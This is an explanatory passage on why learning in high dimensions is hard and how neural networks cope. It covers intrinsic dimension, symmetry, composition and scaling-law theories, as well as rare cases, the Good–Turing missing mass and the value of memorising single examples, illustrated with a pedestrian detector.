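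The combinations are the corners of a cube with one dimension per condition. The course slides of Geometric Deep Learning give a lower bound like the covering argument, using a bump that points up or down at each of the 2^d corners. They state that with far fewer than 2^d examples, any method's squared error is comparable to the average square of the function. Beyer and colleagues describe random corners as one of the worst cases for nearest-neighbour search, which becomes reliable only when the number of examples approaches 2^d. If each of 20 conditions holds half the time, the closest of 1,000 examples to a new case typically differs from it in three conditions.

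More dimensions also make individual cases rarer. With 20 independent conditions that each hold one time in ten, any particular six coincide once in a million cases, as in the detector's table. But there are 38,760 ways to choose six from 20, so at least six of the conditions hold in about one case in 89. With 100 conditions, at least six hold in 94% of cases, so almost every case is an unusual combination even though no single condition is rare.

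Some combinations are much more common than others. With 20 independent conditions that each hold in one case in ten, the 6,196 combinations in which at most four conditions hold cover 96% of cases. The other 1,042,380 share the remaining 4%. A learner can therefore reach a low average error by learning well under 1% of the combinations and nothing about the rest. Those remaining combinations form the long tail that the first section described for words and images.

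Correlation between conditions can greatly change the count. Suppose that one journey in ten takes place in a storm at night, and that each of the six conditions in the detector's table holds 55% of the time on those journeys and 5% of the time on others. Each condition still holds in one case out of ten, but all six coincide in about one case in 360 instead of one in a million. An engineer who multiplied the separate frequencies would underestimate the danger by a factor of almost 2,800. If two of the conditions exclude each other, all six never coincide, and multiplying the frequencies overestimates the danger. To estimate how often a combination occurs, the engineer therefore also needs to know how the conditions depend on one another, and data on that are scarce for the same reason that the combinations are.

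### Search, distance and learning

The phrase "curse of dimensionality" covers several problems that need different remedies. *Measuring Concentration of Distances* lists the growth of search spaces, the growth in the data that many methods need, the concentration of distances, and the formation of hubs (examples that are the nearest neighbour of many others).

A slow search takes more computing time but doesn't require more data. Databases normally use an index, which groups records so that a search can skip most of them. *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* explains that in high dimensions, a single search reads almost the entire index. Beyer and colleagues re-examined published tests of several indexes and found that reading every record in order was usually faster at about 10 dimensions or more. A faster computer or a better index would shorten the search, but wouldn't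 make the nearest example more similar to the new case.

Concentrated distances and hubs affect the quality of the answer only for methods that rely on distances. Removing uninformative measurements or choosing another measure of similarity may help without new data.

Higher dimension also calls for larger models. According to Geometric Deep Learning, when a network with one hidden layer of m units represents a general function of smoothness s in d dimensions, the error falls only as m^(−s/d). With s = 1 and d = 10, halving that error takes 1,024 times as many units, even if the function is known exactly and no data is needed to learn it.

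The covering argument and Stone's rate describe a lack of information, which faster computers and larger models cannot fix. Both depend on the dimension and on how little the learner assumes. If the learner assumes, correctly, that the label is a weighted sum of 100 coordinates plus noise of variance 1, then 10,000 examples reduce the squared error to about 0.01. If it assumes only that the slope is limited, Stone's rate gives an error of about 0.83 for the same number of examples, ignoring constant factors.

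## What lets neural networks learn in high dimensions

Stone's rate and the covering argument apply to a learner whose only prior information about the label is how smoothly it varies. To recognise objects from raw pixels, such a learner would need far more photographs than exist, yet networks trained on about a million labelled photographs do it well. Images must therefore have more structure than smoothness, and networks must be able to use it. Theorists have studied four kinds of structure in detail: inputs that vary in few independent ways, functions made mostly of low-frequency waves, symmetry, and functions built from parts that each have few inputs.

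### Low intrinsic dimension

Suppose a camera photographs a car on a turntable. Each image has 20,000 pixels, but one number, the turntable's angle, determines them all, so the images lie on a curve in a 20,000-dimensional space. A manifold is a curve, a surface or the equivalent in more dimensions. The manifold hypothesis is that real data lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the input space. If the manifold's dimension, called the intrinsic dimension, is m, covering the data to within ε takes roughly (1/ε)^m examples, and m also replaces d in Stone's rate.

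Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, used this idea to explain why loss falls as a power of the number of parameters N. They treated a network as dividing the m-dimensional manifold into about N cells and fitting a flat surface in each. The edge length of a cell is then proportional to N^(−1/m). The error of a flat fit to a smoothly curving function is roughly proportional to the square of the edge length, so a loss that squares this error is proportional to N^(−4/m). They tested the formula on "student" networks trained to imitate random "teacher" networks, where they could vary the dimension, and then on image classifiers and language models.

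The same reasoning applies to data when the network is large enough, because the spacing between examples then limits how finely it can resolve the manifold. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) traces the data exponent in this regime to the intrinsic dimension. If examples greatly outnumber parameters, the gap between the loss and the network's own limit instead shrinks as 1/n, whatever the dimension. In one experiment, merging classes into broader ones left the data exponent unchanged, which suggests that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the particular labels.

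One can also invert the formula to estimate m from a measured exponent. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) identifies the intrinsic dimension with a constant divided by α. In its model, the intrinsic dimension depends on how quickly the strengths of the hidden features fall off rather than on their number, so data with thousands of features can still have a low intrinsic dimension. These estimates are rough because the constant is unknown. For example, a data exponent of 0.34, as in one refit of the Chinchilla formula, gives m ≈ 12 if α = 4/m, about 8 under Stone's rate with smoothness 2, and about 6 for a learner that fits a constant in each cell, with α = 2/m.

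### Measuring intrinsic dimension

Direct estimates of the dimension m use the distances between examples. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, describe three methods. The simplest, TwoNN, compares each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour with its distance to the nearest. If points are spread evenly around it in m dimensions, the second-nearest is more than x times as far away as the nearest with probability x^(−m). The second-nearest is therefore more than twice as far away a quarter of the time in two dimensions, but less than once in a thousand times in ten. TwoNN finds the m that best matches the observed ratios. A maximum-likelihood method uses more neighbours, and GRIDE compares more distant neighbours because noise affects them less.

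Pope and colleagues applied the maximum-likelihood method to common image datasets in 2021. The ranges below come from varying the number of neighbours from 3 to 20. The last column gives Stone's exponent for a function known only to have a limited slope.

| Dataset | Numbers per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension | Stone's data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7 to 13 | 0.22 to 0.13 |
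| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 13 to 26 | 0.13 to 0.07 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 150,528 | 26 to 43 | 0.07 to 0.04 |

All the estimates are far smaller than the number of pixels, but for the same images they vary by up to a factor of two depending on the number of neighbours used. All three methods assume that examples are evenly spread within each neighbourhood. This assumption is less accurate for a neighbourhood of 20 examples than for one of 3, because the larger one covers more of the manifold, but the shortest distances are the most sensitive to noise.

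Text has no natural coordinates, so researchers measure the intrinsic dimension of the vectors that a language model computes from it. Tulchinskii and colleagues treated the tokens of a single text as points and found an average dimension of about 9 in several languages with alphabets and about 7 in Chinese. Joshi and colleagues examined 28 language models answering multiple-choice questions and found that the dimension typically rises through the early layers, peaks and then falls. These measurements describe a model's representation of text, and may differ from the dimension that governs how fast a model learns from text.

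Sometimes no such dimension exists. In *Symmetry without a manifold*, Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026) studied networks that add numbers on a clock with a prime number of hours. The exact solution places the numbers so symmetrically that every point has its two nearest neighbours at the same distance. The ratio of those distances is then always 1, so TwoNN cannot estimate a dimension. When they added a little random noise, TwoNN returned a number that grew as the noise shrank. For points from a real torus (the surface of a ring), the estimate stayed near the correct value of 2. Kam and colleagues warn that experiments with equally spaced conditions can produce the same artefact. They also cite a one-dimensional regression problem with a measured exponent of 1, where Sharma and Kaplan's formula gives 4.

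Intrinsic dimension also doesn't measure how complicated the boundary between classes is. In *The Effect of Manifold Entanglement and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Learning*, Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022) trained networks to separate two intertwined spirals. They varied how tightly the spirals wound around each other (their entanglement), added up to ten dimensions of random numbers, and counted the examples needed to reach a set accuracy. Entanglement had by far the largest effect. Extra intrinsic dimensions made no significant difference when the spirals were loose, but increased the number of examples needed when they were tight. The added dimensions were unrelated to the label, so the experiment may understate how many more examples are needed when they are related. Still, the image datasets in the study with higher intrinsic dimension also had more entangled classes, so some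 of the difficulty that researchers attribute to dimension may come from entanglement.

### Barron's class

A Fourier transform splits a function into waves with different directions and frequencies. In 1993 the statistician Andrew Barron studied functions for which C, the sum over all waves of strength times frequency, is finite. He proved that a network with one hidden layer of h units can approximate such a function with a squared error of at most a constant times C²/h. The exponent of h does not depend on the dimension d. If a method fixes h features before the function is known and adjusts only their weights, its worst-case squared error falls no faster than h^(−2/d). The network's advantage therefore comes from fitting the features as well as the weights.

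With n noisy examples, the squared error of a suitably sized network is at most about C·√(d·ln(n)/n), so the data exponent is close to 0.5 in any dimension. Ignoring constant factors, this bound is about 0.04 for C = 1, 100 dimensions and a million examples. With the same dimension and number of examples, Stone's rate for a function with a limited slope gives about 0.76.

But C can itself depend on the dimension, d. A single wave has the same C in 2 dimensions as in 2,000. For the bump functions in the covering argument, C generally grows exponentially with d, so networks lose their advantage. Nobody knows C for a function such as "this photograph shows a pedestrian". Barron's theorem proves that networks can avoid the curse of dimensionality on some functions, but it is only weak evidence about which real tasks involve such functions.

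### Symmetry

A pedestrian remains a pedestrian when the camera turns slightly and the person moves from the left of the image to the right. A learner with this symmetry built in needs to see a given person in only one position. Convolutional networks come close to this by applying the same small set of weights at every position in the image.

If k transformations leave the label unchanged, each example counts as at most k examples, so the error falls at best as (kn)^(−α) instead of n^(−α), with the same exponent. The detector's images of 200 by 100 pixels have 20,000 possible shifts, but at an exponent of 0.07 that factor would only halve the error. A continuous symmetry removes one dimension for each independent way of moving. Removing two directions of shift and one of rotation from 26 dimensions would raise Stone's exponent from 0.071 to 0.080. Reducing the error to a tenth would then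 take about 3 × 10^12 times as much data, instead of 10^14 times. Symmetry therefore helps greatly when the amount of data is fixed, but these symmetries alone cannot account for learning from a million photographs.

Building the wrong symmetry into a network harms learning. For example, a network that treats all rotations of an image as equivalent cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9, however much data it has.

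### Functions built from small parts

Many functions combine their inputs in stages. Suppose a function has 64 inputs, and a first layer of parts combines them in pairs, a second combines those results in pairs, and so on until one number remains. Each of the 63 parts has only two inputs. Johannes Schmidt-Hieber proved in 2020 that, for parts with a limited slope, a suitable deep ReLU network trained on n examples can reach a squared error of about n^(−2/(2+t)), where t is the largest number of inputs to any part. Here t is 2, so the error shrinks as n^(−0.5), and reducing it to a tenth takes 100 times as much data. Without this structure, the error for 64 inputs would shrink as about n^(−0.03), and the same reduction would take 10^33 times as much data.

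The network does not need to know in advance which inputs belong together. But the theorem assumes that training finds a network of the right size that fits the data nearly as well as possible, and it doesn't show that ordinary training does this. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, by the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), quotes Poggio and Fraser, who call the property compositional sparsity and describe it as a key principle behind successful learning architectures.

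The random hierarchy model, which Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues introduced in 2024, shows how training could find such parts. It generates artificial data from a class label, which produces a pair of symbols. Each symbol produces another pair, and this repeats for several levels. Every symbol can produce any of several pairs, which act as synonyms. With 8 classes, 4 synonyms per symbol and 4 levels, each input has 16 symbols and there are 8.6 billion possible inputs.

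Synonyms have the same statistical relation to the class, so a network can group them once it has enough data to distinguish that relation from chance. It can then treat each group as a single symbol and repeat the process at the next level. Deep networks needed a number of examples roughly equal to the number of synonyms raised to the power of the number of levels, times the number of classes, or 2,048 in this example. Adding a fifth level doubles the input length and raises the number of possible inputs to 3.7 × 10^19, but only quadruples the number of examples needed, to 8,192. For shallow networks, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with input length.

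### From word correlations to a data exponent

The random hierarchy model uses invented symbols, but Cagnetta and colleagues apply the same comparison between correlation and chance to real text in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They use it to predict a language model's data exponent.

For every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, they compare how often the two occur t tokens apart with how often this would happen if the tokens were independent. For example, "umbrella" appears shortly after "rain" more often than it would by chance. The differences form a large table, and its largest singular value, a standard measure of the strongest pattern in a table, gives the strength of correlation at distance t. In real text, this strength falls roughly as t^(−β), where β describes how fast correlations fade.

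A finite dataset blurs the table. With n training tokens, the random error in each entry is about 1/√n. A model can make use of tokens at distance t only if their correlation exceeds this noise, so t^(−β) must be larger than a constant divided by √n. The longest usable distance, t*, therefore grows as

t* ∝ n^(1/(2β)).

The remaining question is how much a longer context helps. The uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, falls towards a floor as the model takes more of the preceding tokens into account. The paper assumes that the part above the floor falls as t^(−γ), where γ is its symbol for how fast uncertainty falls with context. Substituting t* for t gives a reducible loss proportional to

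n^(−γ/(2β)),

so the predicted data exponent is γ/(2β). A large γ means that context is very informative, and a small β means that distant correlations are easy to detect. Both make learning faster.

The derivation requires the model to learn quickly how to use the tokens within t*, so that most of the remaining loss comes from tokens beyond it. This is a strong condition, because the experiments' vocabulary of 8,192 tokens allows about 10^78 possible contexts of 20 tokens, and a method that treated each as a separate case would never learn to use them. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and for methods that count sequences of words. They tested it for their own deep networks on contexts of up to 12 tokens, and the loss at each fixed length fell faster than the overall loss.

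They measured both exponents on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models from scratch on different amounts of each. The last two columns give 95% intervals for the GPT-2-style exponents, from fits to the five smallest datasets and to all the points used.

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Trained models, first 5 points | Trained models, all points |
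|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.149 to 0.175 |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 0.132 to 0.155 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The agreement is good, given that no constant in the formula was adjusted to the learning curves. On TinyStories the match weakens as the fit includes larger datasets. This is consistent with the theory, because t* then approaches the models' maximum context length. The theory also predicts that learning curves for different context lengths will coincide after rescaling dataset size by t^(2β) and loss by t^γ, and they largely do. For the LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, though, the curves line up best with a β of 0.6 to 0.7, which is outside the measured range.

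The prediction depends partly on neural networks. Nobody can count enough long contexts to calculate the entropy directly, so the team estimated γ from the losses of trained models. The estimates agreed across several kinds of model, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. On WikiText, however, the team based its central estimate of γ on only three context lengths. It estimated β from distances of up to 32 tokens, beyond which the correlations follow a different slope. The team also fitted the total loss without subtracting a floor, so its exponents aren't directly comparable with the values near 0.3 from the Chinchilla fits.

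The largest gap is in scale. Even with the largest datasets, usable context reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, while current models accept 100,000 tokens or more. At the TinyStories value of β, doubling the usable distance takes 3.4 times the data. If the same power law held throughout, going from 30 tokens to 100,000 would take about 1.6 million times the data, but the change of slope on WikiText is a reason to doubt that it would hold.

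### Other explanations of the exponents

Several other theories produce power laws. Some derive them from the Zipf distribution of what a model has to learn, and others from intrinsic dimension, as Sharma and Kaplan do. With α = 4/m, the predicted exponents for TinyStories and WikiText would correspond to about 22 and 28 dimensions, well above the 7 to 9 that Tulchinskii and colleagues measured, although the two kinds of estimate describe different things.

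Cagnetta and colleagues also cite two results that don't need a power law in the data. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The overlaps cause interference, which shrinks as the network widens, and the loss can then follow a power law even if the features do not. This explanation mainly concerns model size, so it could hold alongside a separate explanation for data. Barkeshli and colleagues (2026) found power-law learning on artificial tasks such as random walks on graphs, where the data had no explicit power-law structure.

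These results mean that a straight line on a log-log plot is little evidence for any one mechanism. The language-statistics theory has better support because it predicts different slopes for two collections of text before anyone fits the learning curves. Two collections is a small sample, and varying γ and β separately would be a stronger test, but so far researchers have done this only with synthetic data.

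Test loss doesn't always follow a power law. On the clock-addition task, Kam and colleagues found that it fell exponentially as the network widened. An exponential curve with a floor fitted much better than a power law with a floor for all eight clock sizes they tried. The task has a short exact solution and no long tail of further detail to learn, so these results may be a poor guide to language.

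### Whether networks have broken the curse

The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that high dimensionality can be a blessing, and recommended adding variables instead of removing them. Dominitz and Manski argue that the curse of dimensionality is a mathematical property that no algorithm can remove. They complain that some practitioners now believe machine learning has broken the curse and predicts accurately with almost no assumptions. They think deep networks succeed because the functions these networks learn have special structure, and quote Ohad Shamir's remark that theory has replaced the curse of dimensionality with a "curse of sparsity".

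This is mathematically correct. The covering argument holds for every learning method, including any future network, and each faster rate above comes from a theorem that assumes something about the function or the data.

Low intrinsic dimension does not remove the problem either. In *Blessing of Dimensionality for Approximating Sobolev Classes on Manifolds*, Tan, Mukherjee and colleagues proved a lower bound for functions with limited slope on an m-dimensional manifold. For every class of models, some such function is at least a constant times (v + log v)^(−1/m) away from the nearest model, where v is the complexity of the class on a scale similar to the VC dimension. The bound does not depend on the number of coordinates, but halving it takes about 2^m times the complexity, which is 67 million times for 26 dimensions and 9 trillion times for 43. For functions with k bounded derivatives,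 the exponent improves to −k/m. These figures are for model complexity, but Stone's rate gives similarly large ones for the number of examples.

Image classifiers do far better than these bounds allow for the hardest functions, so real tasks must have structure beyond a low-dimensional manifold and a limited slope. Composition is the most promising candidate for this extra structure because it changes the exponent the most and deep networks can exploit it in the random hierarchy model. The evidence that photographs and text have compositional structure is still indirect.

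The objection is weaker as a criticism of practice. Every successful learner needs assumptions, as the no-free-lunch theorem shows, and a true assumption does no harm. The data exponents of language models are far above Stone's rate, which is good evidence that the networks' assumptions hold for most of the text they process. It therefore seems wrong to say that the curse of dimensionality has been "broken", but also wrong to say that it has been "replaced", if that suggests the new curse is as bad as the old one.

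### Structure in common and rare cases

Test scores confirm an assumption mainly where there are many test cases. Dominitz and Manski focus on what economists call identification problems, which more data of the same kind cannot solve. In a May 2024 poll, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded. Without an assumption about the nonrespondents, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%, and contacting more people at the same response rate would not narrow this range.

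The calculation also applies to a rare kind of image that never enters the dataset, because the model's error on that kind could be anything from 0 to 100%. If the kind is missing by chance, collecting more images will eventually include it, but if the cameras never record in the conditions where it occurs, only an assumption or a different source of data can help.

Measurements of structure have the same weakness. Kienitz and colleagues point out that two classes can be easy to separate where examples are dense but badly entangled where examples are sparse, so a measurement dominated by the dense regions underestimates the difficulty. Estimates of intrinsic dimension could mislead in the same way, because the data may lie on several manifolds of different dimensions. In the language theory, the strongest correlation in the whole text determines the usable distance. Links between rare words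 contribute little to that correlation, so a model would probably need more data to detect them than the formula implies.

Whether a learned structure extends to rare cases depends on its type. A true symmetry applies to rare cases as well as common ones. For example, a detector that works equally well at every position in the image will recognise an unusual pedestrian as well in a corner as in the centre. This property does not help it recognise a person lying in the road, because that is a rotation, not a shift.

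Composition helps most with rare combinations of common conditions. Any two of the six conditions in the detector's table, such as rain and glare, occur together in one image in a hundred, or 10,000 in a million. If the right answer depends only on how the conditions interact in pairs, the detector has ample data for each interaction and can handle all six conditions together without having seen that combination. But if glare hides the one part of the outline that the other five conditions leave visible, only images with all six conditions would reveal the problem, and a million images contain about one.

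## Rare cases that a finite dataset misses

Chance decides whether a million random images include even one with all six conditions.

### The chance that a case is absent

Suppose a kind of case has probability p. The probability that n independent examples include none is (1 − p)^n. For small p this is almost exactly e^(−np), where np is the average number of such cases in a dataset of that size. When that average is one, a dataset has no such cases 37% of the time, and when it is three, 5% of the time. A 95% chance of at least one such case requires about 3/p examples, or 3 million for a case that occurs once in a million. Testers use the same formula to work out how long a system must run without a failure to support a claim about its failure rate.

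When there are many rare kinds of case, a dataset will almost certainly miss some of them. If 10,000 kinds each occur on average once in a million images, a dataset of a million images will lack about 3,700 of them. The total probability of the kinds absent from the training data is called the missing mass, and in this example it is about 0.37%.

The missing mass is the total probability of the kinds of example that a dataset doesn't contain. In a dataset of n examples, a kind with probability p adds about p·e^(−np) to it on average, which is largest when p = 1/n. With a million images, a kind that occurs once in a million adds about four times as much as a kind ten times rarer, and about 800 times as much as a kind ten times more common. The more common kind adds little because the dataset almost certainly contains it, and the rarer kind adds less because its probability is so small.

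### The Good–Turing estimate

The engineers can't calculate the missing mass directly, because they don't know the probabilities or even how many kinds exist. The statistician I. J. Good published a way around this in 1953. He credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on wartime codebreaking. A singleton is a kind of case that appears exactly once in the data, and the estimate is

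missing mass ≈ number of singletons / n.

This works because singletons are exactly the examples whose kind would have been missing from a dataset of the other n − 1. On average, the share of singletons therefore equals the missing mass after n − 1 examples, which is almost the same as after n.

Suppose the engineers collect 200 independent sightings of objects on the road:

| Object | Sightings |
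|---|---|
| Branches | 90 |
| Pieces of tyre | 60 |
| Dogs | 25 |
| Mattresses | 13 |
| Ladders | 4 |
| Sofas | 2 |
| Canoe, piano, ostrich, bathtub, kite, wardrobe | 1 each |

Six kinds of object were seen only once in the 200 sightings, so the estimated missing mass is 6/200, or 3%. About one future sighting in 33 should be of a kind that isn't on the list. The estimate is rough because there are so few singletons, and its standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. It also doesn't identify the missing kinds. There are probably many of them, because a single kind that made up 3% of sightings would have only a 0.2% chance of being absent from all 200.

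The estimate assumes independent examples, so near-duplicates make a dataset look more complete than it is. If the engineers counted video frames instead of sightings, the canoe might appear in 50 frames and no longer count as a singleton. The estimated missing mass would then fall towards zero, even though the engineers had learned nothing new.

Even a text with a large vocabulary can leave a substantial missing mass, which is the total probability of the words it does not contain. Herbert Simon's 1955 table of word counts for *Ulysses* lists 16,432 words that occur once among 260,430 running words. If the book were a random sample, about 6% of the words in further text from the same source would not appear in the book.

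### From Zipf's law to a learning curve

The missing mass becomes a learning curve if a learner is right about every kind it has seen and wrong about every other kind. Suppose the k-th most common kind has probability C·k^(−z), where z is the Zipf exponent. A dataset of n examples probably contains the kinds for which n·C·k^(−z) is above 1, which are those up to rank

k* = (C·n)^(1/z).

The kinds beyond that rank have a total probability proportional to k*^(−(z−1)). Substituting for k* gives

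missing mass ∝ n^(−(z−1)/z),

so the data exponent α is (z − 1)/z. The sharp cut-off at k* is a simplification, but the full calculation gives the same exponent. The last column below comes from the full calculation.

| Zipf exponent z | Data exponent α | Extra data that halves the missing mass | Missing mass after a million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 4 times | 0.07% |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 8 times | 0.9% |
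| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2,048 times | 32% |

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives this curve for a learner that only stores the label of each example it sees. Hutter was looking for the simplest model that could produce the small data-scaling exponents of neural networks. A model with a fixed, finite number of parameters normally has an exponent of 1/2 or 1 once it has enough data. Hutter conjectured that smaller exponents require data of unbounded complexity, so that there is always more to learn.

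Hutter's model has several precursors. He points out that it is formally the same as a 1981 model for estimating the chance of discovering a new species. In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2025) says he described the same kind of data source before Hutter did. In *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Novikov (2026) traces the formula to older work on debugging, assembly and repair.

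The same learner has a very different learning curve if all kinds are equally common. With 1,000 such kinds, the missing mass falls as e^(−n/1000), and 10,000 examples reduce it to 0.005%. Novikov concludes that the curve's shape depends mainly on how often different situations occur, and less on the learner. But he shows that other mechanisms produce the same power law, so a measured curve cannot confirm this explanation.

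### Skills instead of cases

A learner that only stores labels is a poor description of a neural network. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead assume that prediction depends on many separate pieces of knowledge or ability, which they call quanta. In their model, a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it acquires the most frequently used quanta first. If the frequencies follow Zipf's law with exponent z and each quantum takes some fixed number of examples to learn, the data exponent is again (z − 1)/z.

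The number of examples needed to learn each quantum, or skill, doesn't affect the exponent, as *Effective Frontiers* also proves for its own model. But if each skill takes 100 examples instead of one, the network needs about 100 times as much data to learn the same skills.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed Zipf's law with z = 1.4. Each input named a subtask and contained 100 binary digits. Each subtask used a particular set of three digits, and the network had to classify their sum as odd or even. The loss on a single subtask dropped abruptly once the training data contained enough examples of it. The average loss over all 500 fell smoothly because these drops came at different dataset sizes, so a smooth scaling law can hide sudden changes in what a network can do.

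The evidence from language models is weaker. In models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size. On most tokens, the loss fell at several sizes, which fits the theory only if predicting one token uses several quanta. They also grouped tokens automatically into apparent skills and found that the frequencies roughly followed the expected power law, but they call this tentative.

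One of the model's predictions can be tested without measuring z. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the loss falls with model size as N^(−(z−1)), and a parameter exponent of α implies a data exponent of α/(1 + α). Kaplan and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.076, which implies a data exponent of 0.071, but they found 0.095. The Chinchilla formula has a parameter exponent of 0.34, which implies a data exponent of 0.25, but the fitted value is 0.28. Both predictions are too low, and *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model usually underestimates the data exponent. That paper's alternative, the "Domino" model, predicts that the data exponent equals the parameter exponent, which is too high for the Chinchilla fit and too low for that of Kaplan and colleagues.

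Dębowski tried to predict the data exponent from text alone. He proved, under broad assumptions, that Zipf's law leads to a power law for vocabulary growth, then to one for the predictability of text, and finally to one for the loss. Combined with measurements of predictability, this result gives an exponent of about 0.2. Kaplan and colleagues found 0.095 using a fit with no floor, while the Chinchilla fits gave 0.28 to 0.37, so these results neither confirm the prediction nor clearly refute it.

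*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) incorporates the quanta model into a joint formula for model size and the amount of unique data. Both limit the number of skills a network can learn, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text is available. Training repeatedly on the same text does not add examples of skills that the text lacks.

### When rarity does not set the exponent

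Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, tested the Zipf exponent on networks that have to generalise. They used the random hierarchy model, but at one level they made the groups that a symbol can produce follow a Zipf distribution instead of being equally likely. A network cannot solve this task by storing whole inputs, because almost every input is new.

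When the networks classified inputs, their error eventually fell as a power law with exponent (z − 1)/z, as in Hutter's model. But the power law began only after a number of examples that depended on the hierarchy. With 25 symbols and 25 groups per symbol, this number is about 625 for two levels and 390,000 for four, according to the theory.

When the networks instead had to predict the next token, as language models do, the hierarchy alone set the exponent. The learning curves had the same eventual slope for several values of z and for data where each symbol had only one group. The loss fell because more data revealed correlations over longer distances. Cagnetta and colleagues later used this mechanism to predict exponents for real text.

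The networks could not work out the rare groups from common ones, so they still needed examples of them. Rare groups changed the level the loss approached, but not how fast the loss approached it. If real text behaves the same way, Zipf's law may be the wrong explanation for the average loss of language models but may still determine which rare facts they lack.

### Why accurate learners memorise single examples

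A singleton is the only example of its kind that a learner sees. It may be useful because its kind will occur again, or it may be an oddity or a labelling mistake. The textbook advice is to ignore such points, since fitting them makes a model more complex. Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that following this advice can make a model less accurate on new data when the data have a long tail of rare kinds.

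He defines memorisation by comparing how often a network labels an example correctly when trained with it and when trained without it. If the network is right 95% of the time when the example is in the training data and 20% when it is not, the memorisation score is 0.75. A high score means that the network could not reliably predict the label from the rest of the data.

In his model, the data contain N kinds of case, and the learner doesn't know how common each kind is. For many kinds, it can't predict the label without having seen an example. In a dataset of 50,000 examples, a kind that occurs once in 50,000 cases has a 37% chance of appearing exactly once, and a kind that occurs once in a million has about a 5% chance. Learning the more common kind is worth 20 times as much, but a learner with a single example can't tell whether it came from the more common kind or the rarer one.

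Feldman's theorem gives the cost of ignoring singletons:

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong),

where τ is the average frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. If such kinds are typically about as common as 1/n, each one is worth fitting. If nearly all of them are far rarer, τ is tiny and the learner can ignore them.

His example has 50,000 kinds and 50,000 samples, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law with z = 1. About 17% of the samples, or 8,500, are singletons, and τ is 0.47/50,000, so the kinds seen once make up about 8% of future cases. A learner that does not fit the singletons has to guess on these cases. With ten equally common classes, a guess is right a tenth of the time, so the learner loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is also 17%. Even the best learner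 has to guess on those cases, which gives it an error of about 15%. Not memorising the singletons raises the error to about 22%.

The same reasoning applies to labels that may be wrong. If the given label is more likely to be right than any alternative, the learner should still fit it, although the benefit shrinks as the likelihoods get closer. If a mislabelled example is of a common kind, the learner can infer the correct label from the other examples, and memorising the wrong one can do harm.

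Feldman links this to the lower accuracy of models trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the model and so prevents it from memorising singletons. He cites private networks that scored 98% on handwritten digits, compared with 99.2% for ordinary networks, and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8%. Private training also adds noise that affects common cases, so the lack of memorisation may explain only part of the difference.

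The theorem assumes that other kinds reveal nothing about the singleton's label. When symmetry or composition lets a network work out the label, memorising matters less. People can also add information the learner lacks, for example by checking the label of a strange image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) criticises current methods for treating valid rare examples and noise as the same thing. It describes proposed tests for separating them, such as whether different trained networks agree about an example. Such tests could reduce the number of useless examples a network has to memorise, but they need information beyond the fact that a kind appeared once.

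### Measuring the value of memorised images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for the effect in real networks. They trained 2,000 networks on the ImageNet photographs, each on a random 70% of the training images, so that for every image they could compare the networks trained with it to those trained without it. Removing one image at a time and retraining would have taken millions of runs.

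About 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 2.6. The memorised images were therefore slightly more useful than average, even though some were mislabelled or odd.

Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs of a training image and a test image in which the network had memorised the training image, and training on it raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs included 1,462 different test images, or 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended strongly on only one training image. In most pairs the two images looked alike. The theory predicts this pattern when a rare kind of image has one example in the training data.

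These results are stronger evidence for the mechanism than for a 7-point loss of accuracy. A gain of at least 15 points on 2.9% of the test images guarantees only about 0.4 points of overall accuracy, though many gains were probably larger and the thresholds leave out weaker effects. Memorisation mattered much less on MNIST, where the images vary less and each digit has many examples.

### Combining features seen once

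Feldman and Zhang's pairs show that memorised images can help with similar images. In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) asked whether memorised features can also help with new combinations.

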